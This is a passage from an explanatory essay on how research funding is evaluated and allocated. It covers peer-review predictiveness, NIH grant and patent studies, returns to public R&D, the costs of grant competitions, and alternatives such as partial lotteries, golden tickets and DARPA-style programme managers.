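Citations measure the attention a paper gets from other scientists, which is only part of what agencies want. A careful study showing that a treatment does not work may save lives but attract few citations. Grants also train students and produce data for other researchers, and citations can miss much of that value. Li and Agha would have preferred to link grants to health and survival, but found such measures too difficult to construct. Patents are closer to practical use, but they may appear many years later, and most grants never lead directly to one.

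A weak link between scores and citations does not prove that reviewers chose badly, because they may have been looking for something other than likely citations. NSF tells reviewers to consider benefits to society, and an NIH panel may favour a dull but necessary study of a rare disease.

Bias can also make review scores look better at predicting results than they are. The scientists who review proposals in a field often later write its papers and decide whom to cite. If they all favor one technique, proposals that use it will get good scores and then many citations, whether or not the technique is any good. Established researchers may also attract citations because they are established. Li and Agha adjusted for applicants' reputations as well as they could, but adjusting for reputation can't remove the effect of a preference shared by a whole field.

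### Does disagreement predict better work?

If reviewers often have good reasons to disagree, their disagreement might help an agency find unusual research. A proposal that one expert loves and three dislike can have the same average score as one that all four consider mediocre, but the first seems more likely to contain a new idea. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has acted on this reasoning since 2017 by letting each reviewer in one of its programmes guarantee funding for one proposal. Others call this guarantee a golden ticket, and NSF proposed trials of it in its 2027 budget request.

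The tests so far do not support choosing proposals by disagreement in the scores alone. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* (Barnett, Glisson and Gallo, 2018) examined 227 successful applications from a pool of 2,063, with a median of ten reviewers each. According to Wang, it found no link between disagreement and later citations. As usual, the sample left out rejected applications. That omission matters even more here, because an application with one enthusiast and several critics would probably have had too low an average to be funded, so the sample probably included few such cases.

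Wang's rejected papers include those cases. After adjusting for average score, papers picked for having one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as papers picked at random. Papers picked by average score ranked almost 8 percentile points higher for citations. Papers picked for the widest spread of scores, in either direction, did somewhat better than those picked for a lone enthusiast, but not clearly better than papers picked at random.

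A real golden ticket might work better than Wang's imitation of one. A reviewer who can use it only once must choose the proposal that deserves it most, and may know things that a score does not record. At ARPA-E, an American agency for energy research, programme directors already choose projects without a panel's ranking and tend to favour those that divide reviewers. Wang cites a study which found that this did not significantly reduce the projects' short-term performance. Wang also measured average citations, and an average over hundreds of papers could easily hide the occasional breakthrough that backing a lone enthusiast is meant to produce.

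## What public research money produces when there is nothing to sell

Suppose NIH funds the biologist, and three years later she publishes a paper on how the soil bacterium repairs its DNA. Eight years after that, a cancer researcher uses one of her methods. Ten years later, a drug company patents a treatment that draws on work by both of them and dozens of other scientists. To judge whether her grant was worth the money, an economist would have to trace the drug back to her paper, decide how much of the drug to credit to her, and work out whether the company would have developed it without her work.

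*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) describes how Novartis drew on decades of government-funded research on gene mutation and cell signalling to develop the leukaemia drug Gleevec. The patents in the paper's data cited 14 scientific papers on average, and a typical patent linked to NIH research was linked to seven NIH institutes. Only 20 per cent of the grants that NIH awarded between 1980 and 1985 produced research relevant to a patent within ten years. Even after twenty years, fewer than 5 per cent of grants had led to research cited in a patent on an approved drug, though some of the most useful results of research are never sold.

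Comparing well-funded fields with poorly funded ones would not show what the grants achieved. Agencies and companies both fund fields that look promising, so fields with more grants would tend to produce more patents even if the grants achieved nothing. Public money might also pay for research that companies would otherwise have funded. Economists have therefore looked for cases where luck or politics, rather than scientific promise, decided who got the money.

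### Scientists on either side of the cutoff

Applicants who just make the payline, the cutoff for funding, are probably about as good as those who just miss it, since scores in that range predict very little. If the funded applicants then do much better, the grant is the likely reason.

In *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) applied this idea to every application for NIH's standard project grant between 1980 and 2000. They found that a grant of about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 per cent. This implies that applicants who narrowly missed out still published about 14 papers each.

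Jacob and Lefgren's result of one paper for $1.7 million should not be read as the price of a paper, because applicants who miss the payline can resubmit, try another agency or go to a foundation. Jacob and Lefgren give this explanation themselves, writing that one would expect such a result if many funders compete to support the same scientists. They could not see all of this other money, so they measured the effect of winning a particular grant, which is smaller than the effect of having money for research. Their method also provides little evidence about applicants far from the cutoff, whether very strong or very weak.

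The same two economists studied NIH's fellowships for scientists who recently finished their doctorates. According to Sampat, they found that a fellowship affected how much the winners published and whether they remained active researchers. Scientists at that stage probably have fewer alternatives after a rejection.

*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (2026), a more recent British study, compares winners of early-career medical awards with unsuccessful applicants, giving more weight to those who most resembled the winners. The two groups did not differ significantly in papers or citations, but the winners went on to raise far more research money. The gap was widest for grants they led themselves, at more than one standard deviation. This complicates the explanation that unsuccessful applicants simply replaced the award, because the funding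 gap should then have been small. Perhaps many of them kept publishing as members of another researcher's laboratory, on someone else's grant. In that case the award mainly affected who became independent, which paper counts don't measure.

More funding does seem to lead a laboratory to publish more papers, though not better ones. *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output* (2022) reports that the average citation score of a laboratory's papers hardly changed with its funding. Laboratories with more money had better-cited top papers, but this was equally true before the money arrived, so funders were apparently choosing laboratories that already did well.

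### Following a patent back to a grant

Another approach is to trace patents back to grants. When a company applies for a patent, it cites earlier work, including scientific papers, and those papers usually acknowledge the grants that paid for them. With a large enough database, a researcher can follow these links across any number of years or fields.

Sampat reports that when he, Danielle Li and Pierre Azoulay did this for NIH in 2017, they found that only 8 per cent of grants led directly to a patent, but 31 per cent produced a paper that a private company's patent cited. Most of the visible transfer between university science and industry therefore happens through published papers, which anyone can read, and much less through the university patents that the Bayh–Dole Act was meant to encourage. If an agency judged the soil bacterium project by whether the biologist patented anything, it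 would probably overlook the project's main route to a useful product.

Azoulay, Clancy, Li and Sampat used a similar method in 2025 to ask what would have been lost if NIH's budget had been 40 per cent smaller. They used review scores to identify the "at-risk" grants, which would not have been funded, and then looked for links between those grants and drugs approved between 2000 and 2023. According to Sampat, 51.4 per cent of the drugs had a patent citing at least one paper from an at-risk grant. For about 12 per cent of the drugs, a quarter of the cited papers came from at-risk grants.

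The first figure is less alarming than it sounds, because one citation is enough for a drug to count, and a drug's patents may cite dozens of papers. A company may cite a paper for legal reasons, to show what was already known, without having learned anything from it. It might also have found the same information elsewhere. (Citations can also understate a drug's reliance on research, because companies need not cite everything they use.) The 12 per cent figure is therefore a better guide to how many drugs depended heavily on the threatened grants, though it does not show that any of them needed the grants to be developed.

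### Windfalls at the payline

To estimate how many patents public money adds, Azoulay and colleagues used differences in funding between research areas that arose by luck from the way NIH combines its scores. An institute usually covers a disease or part of the body, while a study section covers a kind of science, such as cell signalling. The economists treated each pairing of an institute and a study section in a given year as a research area, which gave them 14,085 observations between 1980 and 2005.

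They then looked at the 25 applications on each side of an institute's payline. If chance alone decided which of these were funded, each research area would, on average, get grants for half of its applications in that window. An area with six applications there might by luck get five grants instead of the expected three. At an average grant size of $1.6 million, the two extra grants would be a windfall of $3.2 million. Another area with equally good science might get only one grant from its six applications.

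This experiment works only if review scores close to the payline barely predict the quality of the research. Otherwise, the lucky areas would also be the more promising ones. The economists checked 8,704 funded grants in the window and found no significant relationship between rank and later papers or patents. A windfall in one year also did not predict an area's funding in other years.

They estimated that an extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.7 more private-sector patents, or roughly one for every two or three grants. This figure includes patents that cite papers similar to NIH-funded ones, even if they cite no NIH research. The broader count matters because public money might have merely replaced companies' own research, in which case the total number of patents would not have risen.

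The estimate has a standard error of about 1.4, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no extra patents to more than five. A simpler calculation uses all the differences in funding between areas and years, not just the windfalls. It gives a more precise estimate, 3.6, but is easier to doubt because NIH may have given more money to areas that were about to succeed.

More than half of the additional patents were mainly relevant to diseases other than the one the money was for. The economists give the example of a cancer institute funding a study of cell division in frog embryos, which might help researchers studying ageing or tissue regrowth. So a government that wants to cure a particular disease may learn less than it expects from counting what its own institute achieves.

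They converted patents into dollars in several ways. One used an earlier estimate that the stock market values an additional patent in this industry at about $11.2 million, which makes the 2.7 patents worth about $30.2 million to companies. That is probably an upper limit, because the estimate may include other things that raise a company's value. Another approach counted only patents on drugs that reached the market. An extra $10 million in public funding produced about 0.054 of these patents. The average approved drug has eight patents, so if each contributes equally, the money produced 0.054 ÷ 8, or about 0.007 of a drug. A new drug earned about $3.47 billion in sales over its lifetime, so that fraction is worth about $23.4 million. If all eight patents were essential, each deserves credit for the whole drug, and the figure rises to $187.4 million. The data don't show which assumption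 is right.

Sales are also a poor measure of benefit. Azoulay and colleagues cite estimates that new medicines are worth 4 to 20 times as much to society as to their makers. They also cite sceptics who think the cost of adopting some technologies can make the benefit to society far smaller than the makers' gain. Azoulay and colleagues declined to state a rate of return because it would have suggested more confidence than their guesswork justified.

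### The whole research budget

The economist Matt Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that a study of one agency may not represent public research in general. NIH serves an industry that depends unusually heavily on science and patents nearly everything it can. The alternative is to examine whether the whole country's economy became more productive after the government spent more on research.

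Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) took this approach in *The Returns to Government R&D* and updated their results in December 2025. They measured total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. It rises when people find better ways to use the labour and capital they have.

Congress might spend more on research for reasons that also affect productivity. To deal with this, the researchers read budget documents, committee reports and newspapers about 257 large changes in the research budgets of five federal bodies between 1947 and 2019. They set aside 46 changes that were responses to the state of the economy, such as the extra money for NIH in the 2009 stimulus. The rest had other motives, such as the space race or President Nixon's war on cancer. They then tracked productivity for up to 15 years after each kind of change, adjusting for earlier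 trends and for share prices in high-technology industries, which should rise if investors expect a breakthrough.

For several years after an increase in civilian research budgets, productivity barely changed. It then rose slowly, and was clearly higher after 8 to 15 years. An increase that raised the government's stock of research by 1 per cent eventually raised productivity by about 0.2 per cent. Some of that gain came indirectly, because states and cities also built more schools, roads and power systems. Excluding the effect of this construction, the estimated direct gain was about 0.11 per cent.

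A rough calculation shows how such a small gain in output can be a large return on the money spent. Between the war and 2021, the government's accumulated research, written down as it aged, was worth about 6.6 per cent of a year's GDP on average. Adding 1 per cent to it therefore costs about 0.066 per cent of GDP. If this raises output by 0.11 per cent, the yearly return is 0.11 ÷ 0.066, or about 167 per cent. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate a return of 140 to 210 per cent for civilian research, depending on the method, before allowing for the loss of value as knowledge ages. They credit government research with about a fifth of the growth in business productivity since the war.

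These figures have come down. In the December 2023 version of their paper, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated returns of 150 to 300 per cent. The following February, *Government-funded R&D produces long-term productivity gains* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2024) attributed roughly a quarter of productivity growth to research. The revisions are a reason not to rely on any particular number, though even the lowest estimated return is far above what most investments earn.

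Other economists' estimates are also high, but lower than this. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025), in *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, compare theirs with a return of 67 per cent for all American research and development and 55 per cent for the private part. They think the gap may reflect the government's greater spending on fundamental research, whose benefits spread more widely. They also cite a 2024 study by Arnaud Dyèvre, who used company accounts and patents and found that public research produced two to three times as much spillover to other firms as private research. His study is helpful because its method shares few of the weaknesses of a national time series.

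Those weaknesses are considerable. The evidence comes from one country's postwar history, and a few very large changes in research spending dominate it. NASA accounts for the largest share of the increases in civilian research spending. When Fieldhouse and Mertens left NASA out, the estimated rise in productivity was similar but much less certain. They also acknowledge that statistical methods tend to understate the uncertainty in forecasts this long.

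By contrast, the study found no clear long-run productivity gain from military research, at least within 15 years. Secrecy may slow the spread of military knowledge, and more of the money goes to developing particular products. The gains could also take longer to appear.

### Why one grant looks small and the budget looks large

Studies of how much a grant helps the scientist who wins it address a different question from studies of how much the research budget helps the country, so the first can find a small effect and the second a large one. *The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2015), a study of academic chemistry, points out that researchers in this area have not agreed on what to measure. Some follow individual scientists, and others follow larger units.

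Suppose four equally good biologists apply to NIH, which can fund two of them. A foundation then funds the other two. All four publish about the same number of papers, so a comparison of NIH's winners and losers shows that its grants achieved nothing. Now suppose that NIH closes. All four apply to the foundation, which still has money for only two, and the other two shut their laboratories. NIH's money was paying for half of the research all along, but the comparison could not show it because the losers had somewhere else to go. (If the foundation's money would otherwise have gone to a chemist, the chemist's loss would not show up either.)

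When private money replaces public grants, scientists may also do different work. Fieldhouse and Mertens describe a 2023 study by Tania Babina and colleagues of sudden cuts in federal funding at 22 universities. Researchers in the affected fields published less, especially highly cited work, and started fewer high-technology companies. They produced more patents, because private funders had stepped in and wanted something they could own. A simple count of patents would make the cuts look like an improvement, but these patents were cited less.

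Spillovers widen the difference between the two kinds of study. If the biologist's paper helps a drug company, the benefit shows up in national productivity but not in her list of publications. If it helps the rival who narrowly missed the payline, the rival also publishes more, which makes the grant look less effective. Training is easy to miss for the same reason. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that new doctorates in science and engineering rose by more than 1 per cent about ten years after a civilian budget increase, and most of those graduates would have gone on to work for someone other than the professor whose grant helped train them.

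The study of NIH windfalls falls between the two levels and suggests that rejected applicants do not replace everything they lose. If they did, an area with bad luck at the payline would produce as many patents as one with good luck. But nobody has traced the same dollars from the individual scientist to the national accounts, so this explanation of how the results fit together is plausible but unproven.

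### What this says about the postwar bargain

Guston's second assumption was that research left to scientists would lead to new products and eventually repay the public. Most NIH grants never contribute to an approved drug, but the assumption has held up well on average. Public research in fields whose results an industry uses appears to have returned more than it cost, even by measures that leave out most of the benefit to patients.

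The national estimates offer less support for leaving research to scientists, and Kilgore could have cited them as readily as Bush. Much of the spending behind them went to NASA, which had a set goal and a deadline. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that of each additional dollar of civilian research spending, at most 32 cents goes to basic research and 20 cents to applied research. Practical missions also motivated most of the budget changes.

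These studies also don't show that peers choose well. Testing that would require comparing the projects that peers chose with those that officials, or a lottery, would have chosen from the same applicants, and none of the studies does this. The windfall study comes closest. The extra patents came from applications so close to the payline that their ranking did not detectably predict their results. NIH got those patents by funding more research, and it might have got as many by choosing among the marginal applications by lottery.

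### Harm that never happens

Every method so far relies on counting papers, patents, sales or output. Azoulay and colleagues warn that they missed research that changes medical practice or people's habits, which other economists have found very valuable. Researchers can measure this kind of benefit when the harm is common. For heart attacks, they can compare death rates before and after doctors adopt a new treatment, then put a value on the lives saved.

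Research to prevent rare disasters is much harder to evaluate. Suppose a programme costs 10 million and halves the yearly chance of an accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. If the accident would do 5 billion of damage, the programme is worth 0.5 per cent of that, or 25 million, in its first year alone. But the chance of ten years with no accident is about 90 per cent without the programme and about 95 per cent with it, so an auditor who looks back on ten accident-free years learns almost nothing about whether the money was well spent.

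National statistics would not show the benefit of preventing a disaster, because output stays at its ordinary level and the avoided loss is not recorded. The programme could even look harmful. If it persuades companies to buy safety equipment, they use more labour and capital to make the same goods, and measured productivity falls.

Patents and citations are flawed measures in a different way. A safety method is most useful if everyone adopts it, so its inventors have good reason not to patent it. A paper can also be widely cited without making anything safer. An agency that judged such research by either measure would steer applicants towards things they could sell or topics already in fashion. Much AI safety research has this problem because many of the harms it is meant to prevent have not yet occurred.

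The 25 million in the example came from assuming that the risk was 1 per cent and that the research would halve it. For a new technology, a funder would have to get both numbers from experts, and those who know most about the risk will often be applying for the money. A funder can more easily check the steps between the research and the reduction in risk, such as whether engineers use a new safety test and whether it catches deliberately planted faults.

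## The cost of competing for grants, and the alternatives

In March 2012, Australian researchers sent 3,727 proposals to the National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), the country's main public funder of medical research. NHMRC funded 731 of them. In *On the time spent preparing grant proposals*, Herbert, Barnett and colleagues (2013) surveyed 285 of the applicants and estimated that a new proposal took 38 working days to prepare and a resubmitted one 28. Together, the proposals took about 550 working years, which came to AU$66 million in salaries, or 14 per cent of the scheme's budget.

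That is about 173 working days for each grant awarded, or nine months of one person's working year. The figure depends heavily on the success rate. At a hypothetical agency where each proposal takes 30 days and 15 per cent succeed, there are between six and seven proposals for each award, so applicants spend a total of 200 days per award. If the agency could fund 30 per cent, the total would fall to 100 days, even though each proposal would still take 30 days.

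The Australian figures come from applicants' memories, and only 30 of the 51 research offices that Herbert and colleagues approached agreed to pass on the survey. But applicants answered before they knew the results, so disappointment can't have inflated their estimates. Applicants who spent longer on a proposal were no more likely to win funding. They were also poor at guessing which of their own proposals would succeed. In 92 of the 174 pairs where NHMRC funded one of a researcher's proposals and rejected another, it funded the one the researcher thought less deserving.

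Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, reached a similar total for two British research councils. An average application cost £24,445 in applicants' and reviewers' time, or 3 per cent of the amount requested. Only 23 per cent of applications succeeded, so there were more than four applications for each grant, and their combined cost was 13 per cent of the grant's value. At a 10 per cent success rate, the same applications would have cost 29 per cent. Applicants bore 89 per cent of the cost, so very little of it appears in a funder's accounts. These figures are rough because only 11 per cent of the people surveyed replied.

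Some of the time spent applying is useful. In the British survey, 80 per cent of applicants said that applying had sharpened their thinking, and 85 per cent said it had helped them find collaborators. They were choosing from a list of possible benefits, which probably encouraged them to agree.

### Why a shorter form may not help

NHMRC's applications were 80 to 120 pages long, and nine of those pages contained the main scientific case. NHMRC simplified its form to ask for less, but Medical Xpress' *Grant preparation blowout despite simplified NHMRC process* (2015) reports that applicants then spent 614 working years on their proposals in 2014, up from a revised estimate of 574 in 2012.

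*Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) offers an explanation from the economic theory of contests, which studies how much people put into winning a prize. In its model, each applicant has an idea whose scientific value the agency can judge only from the proposal. A strong proposal takes more work than a weak one, but a good idea is easier to write up well than a bad one, so the agency can learn something about the ideas from the proposals. Applicants keep working until the improved chance of a grant no longer justifies more effort. The agency has no other use for the proposals, so the effort is lost to research, apart from any benefit to the applicant's thinking.

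Suppose that reviewers rank proposals perfectly. The winners must then write proposals so strong that the best unsuccessful applicant would not find it worthwhile to match them. When an agency can fund many projects, that applicant has a fairly poor idea and will not put much work into a proposal. When it can fund only a few, the applicant's idea is nearly as good as the winners', and he or she would do work worth almost the idea's full value to get the grant, so the winners have to write even stronger proposals.

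In an invented example, ideas are worth anything from 0 to 100, spread evenly, and the agency funds one in ten, so every idea worth more than 90 wins. Somebody with an idea worth 90 would give up as much as 90 in other research to get the grant. Under the rule that Gross and Bergstrom use for illustration, the same proposal takes half the effort if the idea is twice as good, so somebody with an idea worth 100 gives up 81. The average winner has an idea worth 95 and gives up 85 to get it funded, which leaves a gain of 10.

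Now suppose that the agency runs a partial lottery, in which reviewers decide which proposals are good enough to fund and the winners are drawn at random from those. If the best half qualify, and each qualifier has a one in five chance of winning, qualifying is worth a fifth as much as a guaranteed grant, so applicants put in a fifth of the effort. But there are five qualifiers for each grant, so the effort lost per grant is the same as if the agency had funded half of all applicants outright.

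| Ideas that can win when the agency funds one in ten | Average value of a funded idea | Research lost per grant | Gain per grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best tenth, with no lottery | 95 | 85 | 10 |
| Best half, by lottery | 75 | 35 | 40 |
| Best four-fifths, by lottery | 60 | 8 | 52 |
| All, by lottery | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The last row is too optimistic. If an agency awarded grants by lottery to anyone who applied, it would soon get many more applications not worth funding, but the model assumes that the set of ideas stays the same. The model also leaves out the chance to resubmit a rejected proposal. Real reviewers make mistakes, which reduces the waste, because a strong applicant has less reason to spend another month on a proposal if it will barely change the odds.

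Winning a grant can also bring rewards unrelated to the research, such as a promotion, and applicants compete for those too. If the example includes a promotion worth 20 to the applicant, the average winner gives up 104 to fund an idea worth 95, so science would be better off without the competition. Universities encourage this competition. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, administrators treat grants as the main measure of success, partly because the indirect-cost payments that come with them fund the university's own projects.

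Researchers have measured much smaller losses than those in the example. A cost of 13 per cent is serious, but far below the value of the grant. The comparison is inexact, because salaries may understate what a good scientist's time is worth and a grant's budget doesn't measure the value of its results. Gross and Bergstrom also did not base their numbers on data. Their more reliable conclusion is that waste must eventually grow as awards become scarcer, and that changing the form does little to prevent this.

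American experience supports the second point. In 2012 two NSF biology divisions replaced a twice-yearly competition with a yearly one in two stages, partly to save applicants work. According to Gross and Bergstrom, the total workload hardly changed, and NSF later dropped the scheme. The Australian finding that extra days didn't improve anyone's chances is compatible with the model, because the people with the best ideas need less time to write a strong proposal. Comparing applicants who spent more time with those who spent less therefore doesn't show what would happen if one applicant halved her own effort.

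Applicants also have good reason to keep applying. *To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015), a survey of American astronomers and psychologists, found that a proposal took its lead researcher 116 hours on average. Time spent on a proposal didn't predict its success, but people who wrote more proposals won more money. *Peer Review, Program Officers and Science Funding* compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, because each scientist gains by submitting more, though all would save time if everyone submitted fewer.

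Quick competitions for small grants can take a lot of applicants' time relative to the money they award. *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* describes an Australian scheme whose applicants spent only about seven days on a proposal and had an answer within eight weeks. But over four rounds it made only 21 awards from 228 eligible applications, and the awards were small. Applicants therefore spent about 135 days for each AU$100,000 awarded, compared with about 28 at NHMRC.

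Funders could also make the work of applying useful whether or not the applicant wins. Bornmann and Schweiger propose that funders rely on registered reports, which are study plans that a journal reviews and agrees to publish before the researchers collect any data. An applicant who got no money would at least have a published plan. This could work well for a clinical trial, but it would suit the biologist less if she expects her first results to change what she does next.

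### Do reviewers penalise novelty?

Leo Szilard, one of the physicists behind the atomic bomb, wrote a satire in 1948 about a rich man who wants to slow science down. As Pollitt and colleagues recount, the narrator tells him to set up a foundation that awards grants by committee, because the best scientists will be busy on the committees and everyone else will choose problems that are almost certain to produce publishable results.

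Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested how reviewers respond to unusual ideas in a real grant competition at an American medical school. They recruited 142 researchers and randomly assigned each one 15 of the 150 proposals, for a total of 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers and applicants did not know one another's names. Random assignment helps separate the effect of harsh specialists from that of a weak field, since reviewers normally get proposals in their own specialty and either could explain low scores.

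Reviewers scored proposals close to their own work 1.1 points lower, on a ten-point scale, than more distant reviewers did. One would expect the opposite if specialists mainly wanted to promote their own fields. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts notice more faults.

One study measured a proposal's novelty by counting how many pairs of its subject keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. A little novelty raised scores, but the most novel proposals scored lower, as did proposals close to the reviewer's own field, by about the same amount. If reviewers share the tendency to mark down very novel proposals, adding more reviewers will not correct it.

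Researchers cannot randomly vary a proposal's novelty without changing its other features. Boudreau and colleagues adjusted for some of those features, but they could not rule out that highly novel projects are worse on average. If they are, reviewers might be right to score them lower, but an agency that funds hundreds of projects might still want to fund more of them for the sake of the few that succeed spectacularly.

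Wang cites a review of 105 studies which concluded that a bias against innovative work was the best-documented effect of grant peer review. Wang also cites a 2025 study suggesting that NIH penalises scientists who change direction when they apply to renew a grant.

### Long grants to people

A funder can avoid judging novel plans by choosing scientists and letting them plan their own work. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American charity, does this by employing leading biologists who stay in their university laboratories. In the 1990s it appointed them for five years at a time, let them change direction freely, and was lenient at the first review. NIH's project grants usually ran for three to five years and required scientists to describe the work in advance.

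In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared HHMI investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They gave more weight to the scientists whose records most resembled the HHMI investigators', and tracked both groups before and after the HHMI appointments. The appointments were associated with 39 per cent more papers, and 96 per cent more papers in the most-cited 1 per cent. HHMI investigators also moved into new topics more often, and published more papers that did worse in citations than any of their earlier work.

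Selection could explain some of this. HHMI was trying to find people who were about to do exceptional work, and its reviewers may have seen promise that the candidates' publications did not yet show. If so, the people it chose would have pulled ahead anyway. The extra failures may reflect higher output rather than risk-taking, since people who publish more papers usually publish more bad ones too. HHMI also gave its investigators generous funding and great prestige, so the study cannot isolate the effect of longer terms or greater freedom. It is still the best evidence available that the terms of funding affect how often scientists do outstanding work.

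Public agencies can copy parts of the arrangement. Since the mid-2010s, NIH's institute for general medical sciences has offered grants that support a laboratory's whole research programme, usually for five years. With such a grant, the biologist could switch from the soil bacterium to a better problem without asking permission. Longer grants also mean fewer applications. To cover 21 years, a laboratory would have to win seven grants if each lasted three years, but only three if each lasted seven.

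The disadvantages are that mistaken choices last longer and past success counts for more. Gross and Bergstrom recommend rewarding completed work as one way to reduce waste, but warn that this can make successful scientists steadily richer and keep newcomers out. Scientists might also start working towards whatever measure of success the funder uses.

### Partial lotteries

New Zealand's Health Research Council began using a partial lottery in 2013, and the Swiss National Science Foundation followed in 2019. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) also lists the European Research Council, the British Academy, Germany's Volkswagen Foundation and Ireland's science foundation as users of partial lotteries. Most of these funders use the simplest design, in which reviewers set a minimum standard and the funder draws at random from the applications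 that meet it.

Applicants in New Zealand favoured a lottery by about two to one, according to Wang, although scientists elsewhere objected to a draw without any review beforehand. Funders say that it saves panels from long arguments about proposals of nearly equal merit. Gross and Bergstrom predict that it would also save applicants time, but this is less certain, since they knew of no direct comparison with an ordinary competition when they wrote in 2019. A lottery also makes it much easier for an agency to learn what its grants achieve, because chance decides who wins and the agency can follow the winners and losers of the draw.

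Goldberg and colleagues object that using a plain draw can mean ignoring what reviewers know. Suppose that one proposal's scores range from 8 to 9, another's range from 5 to 6, and the minimum for entering the draw is 5. Both enter, and the second may win funding while the first does not, even though the first proposal's lowest score is higher than the second's highest.

The Swiss foundation avoids most of this problem. It estimates each proposal's quality and gives a range for the uncertainty in that estimate. If it has money for 20 grants, it sets the funding line at the 20th-highest estimate. It then funds proposals whose whole range lies above the line, rejects those whose whole range lies below it, and draws lots among the rest.

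The foundation calculates the ranges for this method from a statistical model of how scores relate to quality. But a funder that fully believed such a model could use it to calculate the expected value of every possible set of grants. A lottery's expected value is an average over the sets it might pick, so it cannot be higher than that of the best set. Goldberg and colleagues prove that such a funder never needs a lottery to get the best expected result.

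They think a lottery makes sense when the funder can tell that some proposals clearly beat others but cannot put probabilities on the comparisons that remain in doubt. Suppose it can fund only one of two proposals whose ranges overlap. Always picking the first could mean picking the worse one every time, whereas tossing a coin gives a 50 per cent chance of funding the better one, whichever that is. Their method, MERIT, extends this reasoning to large competitions. It considers every ranking that the ranges allow and sets each proposal's chance of funding to maximise the expected number of top proposals funded under the worst of those rankings. It also never funds a proposal while rejecting one that clearly beats it.

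MERIT can handle more than 10,000 candidates in under five minutes on a laptop. In simulations based on real review data, it did much better than the Swiss method in the worst case, which it was designed for. When the simulations used a standard model of reviewers' errors, the two methods did about equally well on average. A funder therefore has reason to choose MERIT for protection from the worst case, but not for better projects on average.

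A further problem with existing lotteries is that a small change in a score can have a large effect, although lotteries were supposed to make such differences matter less. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) gives an example with eight proposals and two awards. The best proposal wins outright, and the next two each have a 50 per cent chance of the other award. If one reviewer gives the fourth-best proposal an extra point, it joins the draw, and all three have a one in three chance. In real data from the Swiss foundation and two computer science conferences, changing one review by one point could change a proposal's chance by more than 30 percentage points.

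Their solution, the Clipped Linear Lottery, makes the chance of winning rise steadily with the score. The funder multiplies every score by the same number, then adds or subtracts a constant. Results below 0 become 0, and results above 1 become 1. The constant is set so that the final chances add up to the number of awards. With two awards and four proposals scoring 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, doubling the scores and subtracting 0.6 gives chances of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. If the second proposal's score rises to 0.5, the funder subtracts 0.7 instead. The second proposal's chance then rises from 0.2 to 0.3, and the third's falls from 0.8 to 0.7.

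Multiplying by a larger number makes the result more like an ordinary ranking, while a smaller one makes it more like a lottery with equal odds. Any rule that limits the effect of a single review will sometimes reject high-scoring proposals. Goldberg and colleagues prove that when a funder accepts 20 per cent of applicants, their rule's worst-case loss is at most 25 per cent greater than the smallest loss that any equally smooth rule could guarantee. They measure that loss by reviewers' scores, so the proof doesn't show which rule would fund research that turns out better.

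The Clipped Linear Lottery suits a funder that trusts the scoring scale but worries about the influence of one reviewer. MERIT uses only the order of the ranges, so it suits a funder that doubts what the numerical scores mean. The Clipped Linear Lottery probably saves applicants less time than a plain draw, because over much of the scale every extra point still improves their chances. Gross and Bergstrom similarly found that lotteries with several tiers gave results between those of an ordinary competition and a single draw.

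### One reviewer's right to fund a proposal

Golden tickets, such as those Villum Fonden gives its reviewers, are another way to fund proposals that a cautious panel would reject. The published study of Villum's programme used interviews and surveys to examine how grantees see risk, and did not compare the grantees' results with those of other projects. Reviewers would often have reason to use a golden ticket. In Swiss data that Wang examined, 53 of 239 unfunded proposals had at least one reviewer who rated them above the funding line.

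Wang imitated a golden ticket by picking rejected conference papers whose highest score was far above the second-highest, after adjusting for the average. Papers picked by average score were cited more, by 4.35 to 11.09 percentile points (95 per cent interval). Wang also compared 698 pairs of papers with the same average score, where only one paper in each pair had a reviewer who rated it good enough to accept. The difference in citations was close to zero.

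This gives an agency with a little extra money a good reason to try the runners-up first. It is weaker evidence against real golden tickets, which reviewers have to use sparingly. Wang could not identify reviewers from one paper to the next, so some of the lone enthusiasts may have been people who give everyone high marks. Golden tickets might also change what people propose, because an applicant who needs only one champion can risk objections that would sink a proposal judged on its average score. Wang's data cannot show whether this would happen, because the papers were written for reviewers whose scores counted together.

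### Programme managers who choose the projects

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), founded in 1958, gives more power to individuals. It hires scientists and engineers as programme managers, usually for three to five years. A manager proposes a technical goal, persuades the agency's leaders to fund work on it, and selects several teams to pursue it in different ways. Experts may advise on the proposals, but no panel's ranking decides who gets the money. The manager follows the work closely and can move money from a failing team to one that is doing well.

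Britain set up the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) on similar lines in 2023, with an initial budget of £800 million. Its programme directors are free to choose what to fund, and they have funded work on AI safety.

This comes close to Arrow's advice to start broadly and narrow down later. An ordinary project grant cannot do that, because the agency commits the money before it learns anything. But the method works only if a manager can describe the goal and recognise progress towards it. A manager could run a programme to build a sensor out of soil bacteria, but milestones would be harder to set for finding out how one of those bacteria repairs its DNA.

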